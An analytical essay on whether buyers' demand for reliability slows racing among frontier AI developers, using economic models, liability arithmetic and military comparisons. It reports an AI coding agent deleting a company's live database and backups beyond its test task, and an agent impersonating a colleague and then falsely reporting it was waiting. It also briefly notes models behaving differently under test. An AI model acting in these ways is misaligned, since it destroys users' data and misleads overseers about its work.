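# Whether demand for reliability restrains racing among commercial frontier AI developers

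## What reliability, racing and restraint mean

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell to the public and to business buyers, meaning organisations that pay for a model and use it in their own work or products. From 2023 to 2025 these companies rushed out new models and products, and many people worried that each was hurrying because the others were.

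According to a well-known argument, armed forces are naturally restrained from this sort of hurry because they avoid unreliable weapons, since their own people suffer when a weapon fails. Businesses also suffer when an AI product fails, and insurers and regulators have their own reasons to ask for proof that it works. The question is whether that pressure has restrained frontier developers by making any of them launch later, test longer or sell a narrower product than they would have otherwise.

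Both kinds of buyer have adopted systems that were not yet dependable. In April 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps and acts on other software or on the world) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, it was working in a test environment when it used an access token with very broad permissions to delete the live data and the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Safeguards at the hosting company, Railway, were also weak, and Railway later patched them and helped recover data.

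The military case is the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. Ukraine's security service stopped using it in 2024 because the drones were vulnerable to Russian jamming, lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. It also called the Altius "battle-ready", a claim that DroneXL (2025) contrasted with two crashes in routine US Air Force tests. The Altius was fielded, or supplied to operational forces, before it was dependable, though the security service eventually gave it up.

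### Reliability, capability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user intends, across repeated attempts and in unfamiliar conditions, such as the jamming that the Altius encountered. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended.

Capability is what a system can do at its best, which can differ greatly from what it does reliably. If an agent solves a certain task 70% of the time and each try is independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries 99.8% of the time, but on all five only 17% of the time. The first figure may be enough for a sales demonstration, but a business that runs the task every working day depends on the second. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR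 found that the tasks models could finish 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could finish half the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability further. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with changed conditions and reports confidence that matches its results, and how bad its failures are. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of runs scores 0.16. One that fails every time scores a perfect 1 because its outcome never varies. A buyer can plan around a tool that never works on a given job, but consistency is valuable only when combined with capability.

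Reliability is also distinct from safety for third parties, meaning people harmed by a system who neither sold, bought nor used it. When deciding on bail, some courts consult software that scores how likely an accused person is to miss a court date or reoffend. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that biases in these tools are more likely to harm the accused than the purchasers. The tool may return the same score for the same file every time, never crash and save the court hours of work. But if it wrongly rates someone as high-risk, that person may be jailed, and the court never learns of the error because a detained person has no chance to show up as promised. The court is satisfied with the tool and has no particular reason to complain to the vendor. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls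 on third parties and so does not enter the decisions of those who cause it.

This literature uses the word "safety" inconsistently. Rabanser and colleagues use it narrowly, for limits on how severe an agent's failures are. Askell and colleagues call a system safe when it reliably works as intended, which is nearly the definition of reliability above. If the intent is the user's, a model that writes a convincing scam every time a fraudster asks would also count as safe under that definition.

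What buyers test has even less to do with preventing catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues treat everyday malfunctions separately from loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. A good reliability record is weak evidence that this won't happen. Models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous tendency, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can score well on their measures while pursuing goals at odds with its user's. Feedback from use is also limited, because buyers learn from failures that are frequent and small enough to survive. Askell and colleagues note that a company can lose no more in a catastrophe than it is able to pay, so it may give the worst outcomes too little weight.

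### The arithmetic of long tasks

Reliability is harder to achieve for agents because they chain many steps together. If a task needs N correct steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it finishes the task with probability p^N. An agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable per step finishes it about 8% of the time.

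| Accuracy per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 50 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the longest task an agent can finish with success rate s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. A buyer who wants a 50-step task finished 99% of the time therefore needs an agent that errs about once in 5,000 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, makes the same calculation with time instead of steps, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent that succeeds half the time on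 ten-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes.

Under the same formula, halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. A developer that wants its agents to do longer jobs therefore has a reason to cut errors even if no buyer demands it, and work on reliability may be hard to tell apart from work on capability.

All of this assumes that steps are independent, but real steps are not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. After the early mistake, the later steps had almost no chance of being useful.

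Sinha and colleagues deliberately produced a milder version of this. They gave models a list of words with numbers attached and told them which numbers to add to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Then they planted errors in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

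Dependence can also help, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, an agent with no outstanding error has a 3% chance of making one at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. Without recovery, the agent avoids irreversible failure over 100 steps about 10% of the time. With a 25% chance of recovering from an error at each step, it does so about 60% of the time.

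It is still unsettled whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a real task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it accelerates. Ord dropped his earlier assumption of a constant rate and concluded that the risk declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why the usual success curves cannot support Ord's later conclusion. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, with a constant risk per minute in each group, agents will fail nearly all the long hard tasks. The long tasks they finish will then be mostly easy ones, and the average curve will flatten as if the risk were falling. Comparing repeated runs of the same task avoids this problem. When Zhao did so, one release of METR's data pointed towards rising risk for five frontier models, under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In another release, the result depended on how METR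 had obtained its human times. The p^N calculation is therefore best read as a baseline.

Users can also improve reliability by checking an agent's work. If a person checks every step of a 95% accurate agent and corrects four errors out of five, the effective accuracy is 99%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps without an error rises from 8% to 61%. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this kind of review. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, using an AI model to annotate them, and found that in 72% the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. But checking takes time, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. A buyer who can check an agent's work easily may also buy sooner, and so put less pressure on the developer to make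 it reliable.

### Racing and restraint

Racing means releasing or developing sooner, or with less testing, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. Speed alone is not racing, because a company with no competitors might still move fast for the revenue.

Askell and colleagues start from a contest in which the largest reward goes to whoever is first. If one company spends less on safety to gain speed, its rivals can expect to place lower, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. All of them may end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, with riskier products. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be missing, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers. It still applies without a finish line, because companies can race indefinitely just to stay ahead.

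Restraint means a later release, a longer test, a narrower product or a cancelled launch that would not have happened without the pressure in question.

- **The release date.** The developer could hold the launch from March to June, or drop it.
- **The testing before release.** It could run each kind of booking a thousand times instead of a hundred. If the testers start early enough, the launch date need not move.
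- **The product's scope.** It could let the agent search for flights but leave payment to a person.
- **The pace of research behind it.** It could train the next model more slowly.

A developer can do everything else on this list without doing the last item. It can hold back a product for months while its researchers continue at full speed, perhaps using the unreleased model themselves. Business buyers deal with products, so their refusals to buy directly affect launch dates, tests and scope. They affect research mainly if lost sales leave less money for it. A claim that demand for reliability slows the AI race as a whole therefore needs evidence about research, because launch dates don't show whether research has slowed.

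Launch dates are weak evidence of restraint. A product can be late because chips were scarce, a training run failed, or the marketing department preferred a later date. Delays for safety also have different causes. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies were responding to the danger of misuse, and business buyers' demand for dependable software had no obvious part in it. A developer that delays a launch may also still be racing, for example if it holds a product for one month but would have held it for six without rivals. Attributing restraint to buyers requires evidence closer to the decision, such as internal records, a customer's refusal followed by a change of plan, or a comparison with a similar product whose buyers cared less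 about reliability.

### Who stands where

The pressure has to travel from whoever suffers a failure to whoever can prevent it. Several parties stand along the way.

| Party | Place in the chain | How a failure reaches it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Funds the developer | A stake that loses value | Supply or withhold money, press for speed or for care |
| Developer | Builds and sells the model | Lost sales, lost reputation, lawsuits | Delay, test, narrow or cancel |
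| Business buyer | Pays for the model and puts it to work | Outages, lost data, angry customers | Refuse, pay less, limit the system's access, check its work |
| End user | Works with the finished product | Wasted effort, bad advice | Catch errors, complain, stop using it |
| Insurer | Covers losses for a premium | Claims | Charge more, ask for tests, write an exclusion |
| Regulator | Sets and enforces rules | Public harm and blame for it | Require tests, fine, forbid sale |
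| Third party | Outside every one of these dealings | Injury, lost liberty, lost money | Sue if the law allows, campaign for rules |

An exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy that removes a kind of loss from cover. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. Without new regulation, it is the main way a third party's loss becomes a cost to a developer or buyer.

Pressure can weaken at any of these links. Askell and colleagues stress that buyers mostly cannot judge how risky a complex model is, and that the developer may be wrong about it too. Pressure also depends on whether a chain of contracts connects the people harmed to the vendor. TechRound reported that after the PocketOS deletion, rental customers arrived to collect cars and could not be matched to their bookings. They were third parties, since they had neither bought nor used the agent, but they could complain to the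 rental firm, which could complain to PocketOS, which could choose a different tool. The person wrongly held in jail is not a customer of the court and has no such connection to the vendor.

There are three views on how much this pressure affects developers. In the first, users need dependable systems and will delay or refuse purchases until they get them, so developers hold products back until they are ready. In the second, competition rewards whoever ships first and much of the harm falls on third parties, so buyers' caution is too weak to slow any developer. In the third, buyers do get better products, but developers make the improvements while launching and researching as fast as before.

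## The view that users' need for dependable systems restrains developers

### The military argument

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He also served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*.

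In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Jordan Schneider interviewed Horowitz about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Horowitz argued that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". An unreliable weapon by definition works badly, and the lives of the commanders and operators who use it may depend on it, so they are "strongly incentivized to get it right".

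Horowitz considers an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. The Pentagon tests and evaluates all its weapons, and a human must answer for every use of force, whatever the weapon. He therefore isn't very worried about an unreliable swarm of American drones causing chaos, though he allows that the worry may be justified for some other militaries. He agrees with Anthropic that large language models are not ready to run autonomous weapons, and he doubts that a weapon run by one would pass the Pentagon's review. If he is right, that would be restraint in the full sense, because the user would reject the product before anyone fielded it.

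Horowitz limits the argument himself. He worries less about troops in the field than about senior officers and officials who consult AI dashboards far from the fighting and trust them too much. The troops' training, procedures and incentives "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders", he told Schneider.

His standard of readiness also compares a new system with the existing one, so it can favour the new system when the existing one is failing. Russian jamming kept cutting the link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones. Some Ukrainian drones can now fly the last kilometre and strike without the link, which Horowitz calls an absolute necessity for armies fighting under heavy jamming. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a similar point about nuclear forces. Militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, but a state that is confident it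 could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take risks with AI than one that is not. The demand for reliability therefore restrains militaries most when the weapons they already have are reliable.

### The commercial argument

The commercial version of this view holds that businesses value trust, so the market will reward safe AI. The company most closely associated with it is Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. In an interview in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario said that many of the company's early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making facts up.

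By late 2025 Dario Amodei was speaking of "synergies" between safety research and sales, Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025). "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei said. The argument is that business buyers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent things, and that research into making models follow human intentions helps to produce one. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer its model, Claude, because they trust it to do what they ask. Amodei adds that business customers give a developer better incentives than consumers do, because a company that relies on advertising gains by making its product addictive.

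Some buyers' behaviour fits this account. Salesforce, which sells business software, moved closer to Anthropic under pressure from its customers, especially those in finance and health care, who felt that Claude was more secure than its competitors. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some work in its office software. By mid-2025 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI from businesses that build on its models, $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion, according to figures the companies gave investors.

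But these buyers had various reasons. Microsoft found Claude better at spreadsheets and presentations, and the design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to its performance on tasks that businesses care about, and notes that a close partnership with Amazon also brought in customers. Only the Salesforce case is mainly about trust. The other cases show that businesses will change supplier for a better product, and the argument depends on this, but the product may have been better because it was more capable rather than more reliable.

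Anthropic also has an interest in the claim because it uses the claim to sell its products. An Anthropic information sheet presents the company's safety research as a way of ensuring that AI remains a reliable tool for enterprises. In a related appeal to investors, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its initial public offering, describes its corporate structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, writes that this positioning has reassured corporate buyers but may alarm the general public. Although passengers want safe planes, airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising.

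A harsher critic, Heidy Khlaaf, says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She says the company has focused on possible catastrophes and given too little attention to ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, Anthropic's best-known safety work is not aimed mainly at the reliability its customers want.

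In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder still. That work would not be a burden if customers paid for all of it. His account is still compatible with customers paying for some of it, if Anthropic does the rest for other reasons.

Anthropic is a poor test case because it has other reasons for restraint. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. After the share sale, its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will be able to elect most of the board. Its leaders therefore have unusual freedom to act on their own beliefs about risk. If Anthropic held back a model, an outsider could not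 easily tell whether customers had influenced the decision.

### The economics of informed buyers

The theory behind the commercial argument comes from research on product safety going back to the 1970s, which Askell and colleagues draw on. According to this research, a company has several reasons to make its products safe even when no one requires it to. Informed buyers refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. Failures damage the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to consider these consequences before they occur.

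Informed buyers reward reliability. Suppose, for example, that a completed task is worth V to a business, a failed one costs it L, and an agent succeeds with probability r. The most the business should pay per task is rV − (1 − r)L. If V is $100 and L is $400, a 95% reliable agent is worth $75 per task and a 99% reliable one is worth $95. At 80% the agent is worth nothing, and below that the business should refuse it even if it is free.

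Now suppose the business cannot tell the 95% agent from the 99% one and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. It will pay $85 a task for either. The developer of the better agent earns nothing extra for the additional work, and the developer of the worse one is overpaid by $10 a task.

A similar calculation applies to repeated dealings. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of m each year, and the developer values each year's profit at only a fraction d of the previous year's, because it is later and less certain. The customer's future business is then worth m × d/(1 − d), or $4 million if m is $1 million and d is 0.8. If launching early raises the chance of losing this customer by ten percentage points, the expected loss is $400,000, and the developer should wait unless the early launch earns it more than that from the same customer.

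The result depends heavily on d. If d is 0.5, the expected cost of launching early falls to $100,000. A developer might choose a value this low if it expected customers to leave for the next impressive model whatever it did, or doubted that it would still be in business. Fierce competition can therefore weaken the incentive not to launch early.

Askell and colleagues attach further conditions. Besides accurate information about its own product, the developer needs managers who make sensible decisions about risk. Buyers must learn about safety either before release or from what goes wrong afterwards. They acknowledge in a note that even the effect on reputation is less regular than the simple theory implies. They conclude that AI companies have the same kinds of incentive as other companies, but apparently weaker ones.

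### Four premises

The military and commercial arguments share a structure. Each needs four things to be true:

1. The user suffers when the system fails.
2. The user can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.
3. The user can refuse the unreliable one.
4. Refusal hurts the maker enough to change its plans.

The argument needs all of its premises. Buyers who suffer badly from failures put no pressure on developers beforehand if they cannot foresee the failures, or if they foresee them but have to buy anyway.

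**Suffering.** Armies suffer when their weapons fail, or at least the people who carry the weapons do. Companies suffer from failures to very different degrees. At the event where Amodei gave his 2023 interview, the chief technology officer of Medtronic, a medical device maker, asked him about AI in machines that act on the physical world and remarked that "you can't afford to be wrong". A marketing team that asks a model for ten slogans loses little if nine are bad. In the formula above, L is enormous for Medtronic and close to zero for the marketing team, so developers face strong pressure from some customers and hardly any from others.

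Armies have testing organisations to tell good systems from bad ones, although Horowitz concedes that it is hard to work out how to test large language models for safety-critical uses. A company can try a model on its own work. The drug maker Novo Nordisk evaluated many models before building a system around Claude to compile clinical trial reports, which cut the job from at least 12 weeks to 10 or 15 minutes, according to Kahn.

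Trials of this sort reveal common faults much better than rare ones. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, assuming the runs are independent and resemble real work. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that a tester can say a million things to a model and still not know that the next one would have produced something very dangerous.

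Everyday experience can also make users less careful. Schneider told Horowitz that he had grown tired of approving each action by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had found a setting that let it act without approval. He said it had been "totally fine so far". But even 60 trouble-free sessions would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 5% per session, and one failure may be enough to lose a database.

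An army at peace can usually refuse a new weapon and keep the one it has, but an army whose drones are being jammed has less choice, as the Ukrainian case shows. A company can refuse a model by continuing to use its staff and old software, or by choosing another model for each job. Figma, for example, uses Claude for one product and models from OpenAI and Google for others.

A company that refuses one developer and buys the most reliable model on offer still rewards a developer for being ahead of its rivals, even if that model is not very dependable. Developers then have a reason to compete on reliability, but one of them may be able to win that competition while launching early. Only buyers who are prepared to refuse every developer create a minimum standard that all developers have to meet. None of the buyers in Kahn's account did this, but an article about Anthropic's commercial success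 is unlikely to include buyers who did.

A weapons company may have one government as its main customer, so a single refusal can end a project. Anthropic says it has more than 300,000 business customers, and losing one would usually have little effect on it. A customer can put more pressure on a developer when it is a large company buying on behalf of many others, as Salesforce does.

Kahn writes that in late 2025 most enterprises were willing to pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, though he warns that this could change as the models become more alike. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told him that a coding product built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. When two models are both good enough for a job, buyers may choose the cheaper one, and developers then earn less from further work on reliability.

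To restrain a developer, lost revenue also has to slow its releases. A developer that loses sales because its model makes errors can fix them in the next version without delaying its release. Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic was releasing a new and significantly better model every three to four months. That pace isn't evidence of restraint, but it doesn't disprove the argument either, since Anthropic might have moved even faster without customers who demanded reliability.

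### Who decides and who suffers

The main flaw in the analogy is that Horowitz's commander decides whether to use a weapon and also suffers if it fails, whereas when an AI developer releases a model that fails, its customer suffers. The commander's fear of failure therefore affects the decision directly, while the developer is affected only later, through complaints, refunds or lost sales, and usually loses much less than the customer. When PocketOS's database disappeared, the company and its clients had to live through the outage. For Anthropic, whose model reportedly ran the agent, the most obvious harm was to its reputation and future sales.

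Part of this difference comes from comparing the wrong people. A commander doesn't build weapons, and the contractor who does is usually far from the front. The commander's closest business counterpart is the manager who decides whether an agent gets access to the company's live database, and the contractor's is the AI developer. In both settings, the maker is restrained only if the user's refusal to use the product reaches the maker.

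Users' need for dependable systems can restrain military contractors more directly than commercial AI developers. A contractor cannot supply an army with a weapon unless the army accepts it, so the army tests the weapon before fielding it. An AI developer can release a model worldwide without any particular customer's agreement, and then see who buys it.

A defender of the commercial argument can reply that contracts, reputation and lost renewals close the gap. A contract can require the developer to pay for an outage. Other businesses can hear about one customer's bad experience before they buy. And a business that pays by the month or by the request has more power than an army that has bought a stockpile of missiles, because the business can stop paying soon after a failure, while the army has already spent the money. Microsoft's move to Claude shows that even a large stake in a developer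 doesn't guarantee that a customer will stay with it.

Developers also suffer directly from unreliability when they use their own models. By late 2025, Claude was drafting about 90% of Anthropic's code, which human programmers checked and edited, so an unreliable model would waste their time. With the testing company Andon Labs, Anthropic also put Claude in charge of vending machines at its San Francisco headquarters. Kahn recounts that the model told employees to pay into an account that didn't exist, offered all of them a 25% discount and stocked tungsten cubes. Anthropic, which would decide whether to release the model, lost money on these mistakes. The sums were small, though, and a hospital or bank could expect to lose more from its own failures.

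The reply works best for failures that are frequent and easy to trace. If a model regularly breaks its customers' code, they will notice, blame the right company and leave, and the developer can foresee this before launch. The developer gets much less warning of rare failures. Blame may also be hard to assign when several companies are involved, as in the PocketOS deletion. A contract can settle in advance who pays, but only within its terms. If the contract caps the developer's payment at a year's fees and an outage costs ten times that, the customer bears nine-tenths of the loss.

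## The view that competition and harm to third parties defeat that restraint

A developer that delays a launch to prevent a large loss may lose customers to a rival, so one argument against the commercial view is that being first is worth more than being dependable. A developer that causes such a loss also usually pays for only part of it, which supports a second argument, that much of the harm falls on third parties whose losses the developer has little reason to consider. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, makes both arguments, writing that developers rush to capture the profits first and also neglect safety because of "privatized profits but socialized harms".

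### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm. Another month of testing would cut the chance to 5%, preventing $25 million of harm on average, but the developer would lose $15 million of business to its rivals. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would gain $10 million by waiting. If it had to pay for half, waiting would save it $12.5 million and cost it $15 million, so it would launch without the extra testing. It would wait only if it had to pay for at least 60% of the harm. If the delay cost it only $5 million, 20% would be enough.

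In general, the developer waits if s × (p₀ − p₁) × H is at least c. Here H is the size of the harm, p₀ and p₁ are its chances without and with the delay, s is the share of the harm that the developer bears, and c is what the delay costs it. Business buyers can raise s through refunds, contract claims and lost renewals, which return part of a loss to the developer. Buyers who would rather wait for a tested model also lower c, because they don't leave during the delay.

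Either argument can succeed without the other. If a month's delay cost $30 million, the developer would launch early even if it had to pay for all the harm. A developer with no rivals would lose only $2 million by receiving its revenue a month later, but it would still launch early if it bore less than 8% of the harm.

The example may overstate the benefit of waiting. Customers who leave during the delay may switch to a rival's model that is just as risky, so some of the $25 million of harm would happen anyway. But most of the $15 million is not a loss to society, because rivals receive it.

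### Why being first may be worth more

Askell and colleagues list several reasons why a company might gain by being first. It can patent its inventions or keep them secret, and its customers may find it costly to switch later. It can also acquire scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

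Askell and colleagues argue that rivals could keep matching one another's safety cuts until winning is barely worthwhile. They add that competition doesn't always have such bad results, since customers benefit from price wars even though companies dislike them. They also ask why drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. Companies can then compete fiercely without falling below an acceptable minimum level of safety.

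In *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when a race to the bottom should occur. In their model, two firms each choose whether to launch an AI system now or test it first and perhaps launch in a second period. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs the firm L, and the firm then withdraws it. If only one firm launches early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

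For example, suppose that each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that L is 5, and that an early launcher keeps 80% of the market. Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe system, that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and that both periods count equally. Each firm's expected profit over the two periods is then as follows.

| This firm's choice | If the rival launches now | If the rival tests first |
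|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Test first | 0.16 | 0.40 |

If both firms test first, there is an 80% chance that the systems are safe and each firm gets half of the second-period market, for an expected profit of 0.40. A firm that launches alone expects to lose 0.20 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5) but make 0.64 in the second, because it keeps most of the market. Its expected total is 0.44, which is more than it would make by testing. The other firm has the same incentive, so both launch early and expect to make 0.30 each, less than if both had tested.

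The outcome depends on how much of the market an early launcher keeps. If it keeps 70%, each firm would launch if it expected the other to launch, and test if it expected the other to test. Choi and colleagues call the case where both launch a race driven by fear of missing out. If an early launcher keeps 60%, each firm would test regardless of what it expected the other to do.

With the 80% market share, both firms would also test first if L, the developer's own loss from failure, rose above 6.4. Lost contracts would add to L in the same way as legal damages, so buyers could stop this race if they were demanding enough to raise L by about 28%.

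Choi and colleagues also find that competition can instead make firms launch less than they would if they maximised their joint profit. If internal tests miss many faults and the two systems are likely to share them, each firm may hold back and let the other discover the faults by launching. When the danger is high enough, neither firm launches first whether they compete or cooperate. Competition should therefore cause the most reckless launches at moderate levels of danger, when a firm expects a modest loss from launching early and a large reward if the system turns out to be safe.

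*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, partly because safety work is hard to separate from improving the product. However, it concludes that developers neglect catastrophic risks.

### Harm that nobody charges to the developer

The third-party argument applies even to a developer with no rivals. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. They give the example of an AI system used to make non-consensual intimate images, which cause victims psychological and social harm. The system may be reliable, since it does what its user intends, so buyers' demand for reliability doesn't help the victims. A more dependable image generator could make things worse for them.

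Ordinary products also harm outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. But because bad brakes also endanger the driver, buyers' concern for their own safety helps protect pedestrians. Third parties don't get this protection when a failure leaves the buyer unharmed, as when the bail software wrongly rates someone as high-risk.

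Buyers, courts or regulators can still hold a developer responsible for third parties' losses. Askell and colleagues doubt that any of them will do this well enough.

Buyers mostly cannot judge a complex model's risks in advance. They could wait to see which systems fail, but this leaves them and the public exposed in the meantime, and waiting does not help if a failure is irreversible. Tsoy (2026) argues in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that even a provider's own customers may not pay it for all the benefits of its safety work.

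Courts need to establish who caused the harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is difficult because developers, application builders, the organisations deploying a system and its users share responsibility, and because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. Future generations cannot sue, and some harms are too diffuse for a lawsuit. If AI-generated text makes people trust online sources less, for example, it is hard to hold any one company responsible.

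Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can often move to another country to avoid strict rules. AI systems can also fail faster than officials can react, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes. When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, few rules were aimed at AI. By early 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some safety practices, though Bengio and colleagues report that most were still voluntary.

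A developer can have the right incentives while paying for only part of the harm it causes. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a developer without rivals receives only some of the benefits of its product and pays for only some of the harm. Its launch decision is best for society when it pays D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the consumers' gain as a multiple of the developer's profit. If consumers gain as much as the developer does, it should pay for half the harm. If it had to pay for all of it, it would wait too long to launch. With rivals, even a developer that pays the right amount may launch early to take market share.

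### When the harm would destroy the developer too

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) explain why developers might keep racing even if a failure could destroy them along with everyone else. Their model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

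Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms increases total speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. One explanation is that with more rivals, each firm can gain more at their expense and so has more reason to spend on speed. A lone firm has no rivals to beat, so it has no such reason to hurry. If two equal firms compete, each starts with half the chance of winning and can take the other half from its rival. If five compete, each can take four-fifths from the others.

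Firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose AGI had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever firm built it. In a catastrophe, every firm would lose 100. Otherwise, the firm that built AGI would gain 100 and the others would gain nothing. Building AGI would then be worth −20 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100), but letting a rival build it would be worth −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, yet each would rather build it than let a rival do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region", and argues that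 well-designed liability could still deter unsafe launches.

The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. But when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number, extra resources raise that risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms, though it might help in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

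Whether more firms make a race more dangerous depends on how the race works. An earlier paper, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), models firms whose risky activity threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once two firms compete, and adding more makes them less reckless.

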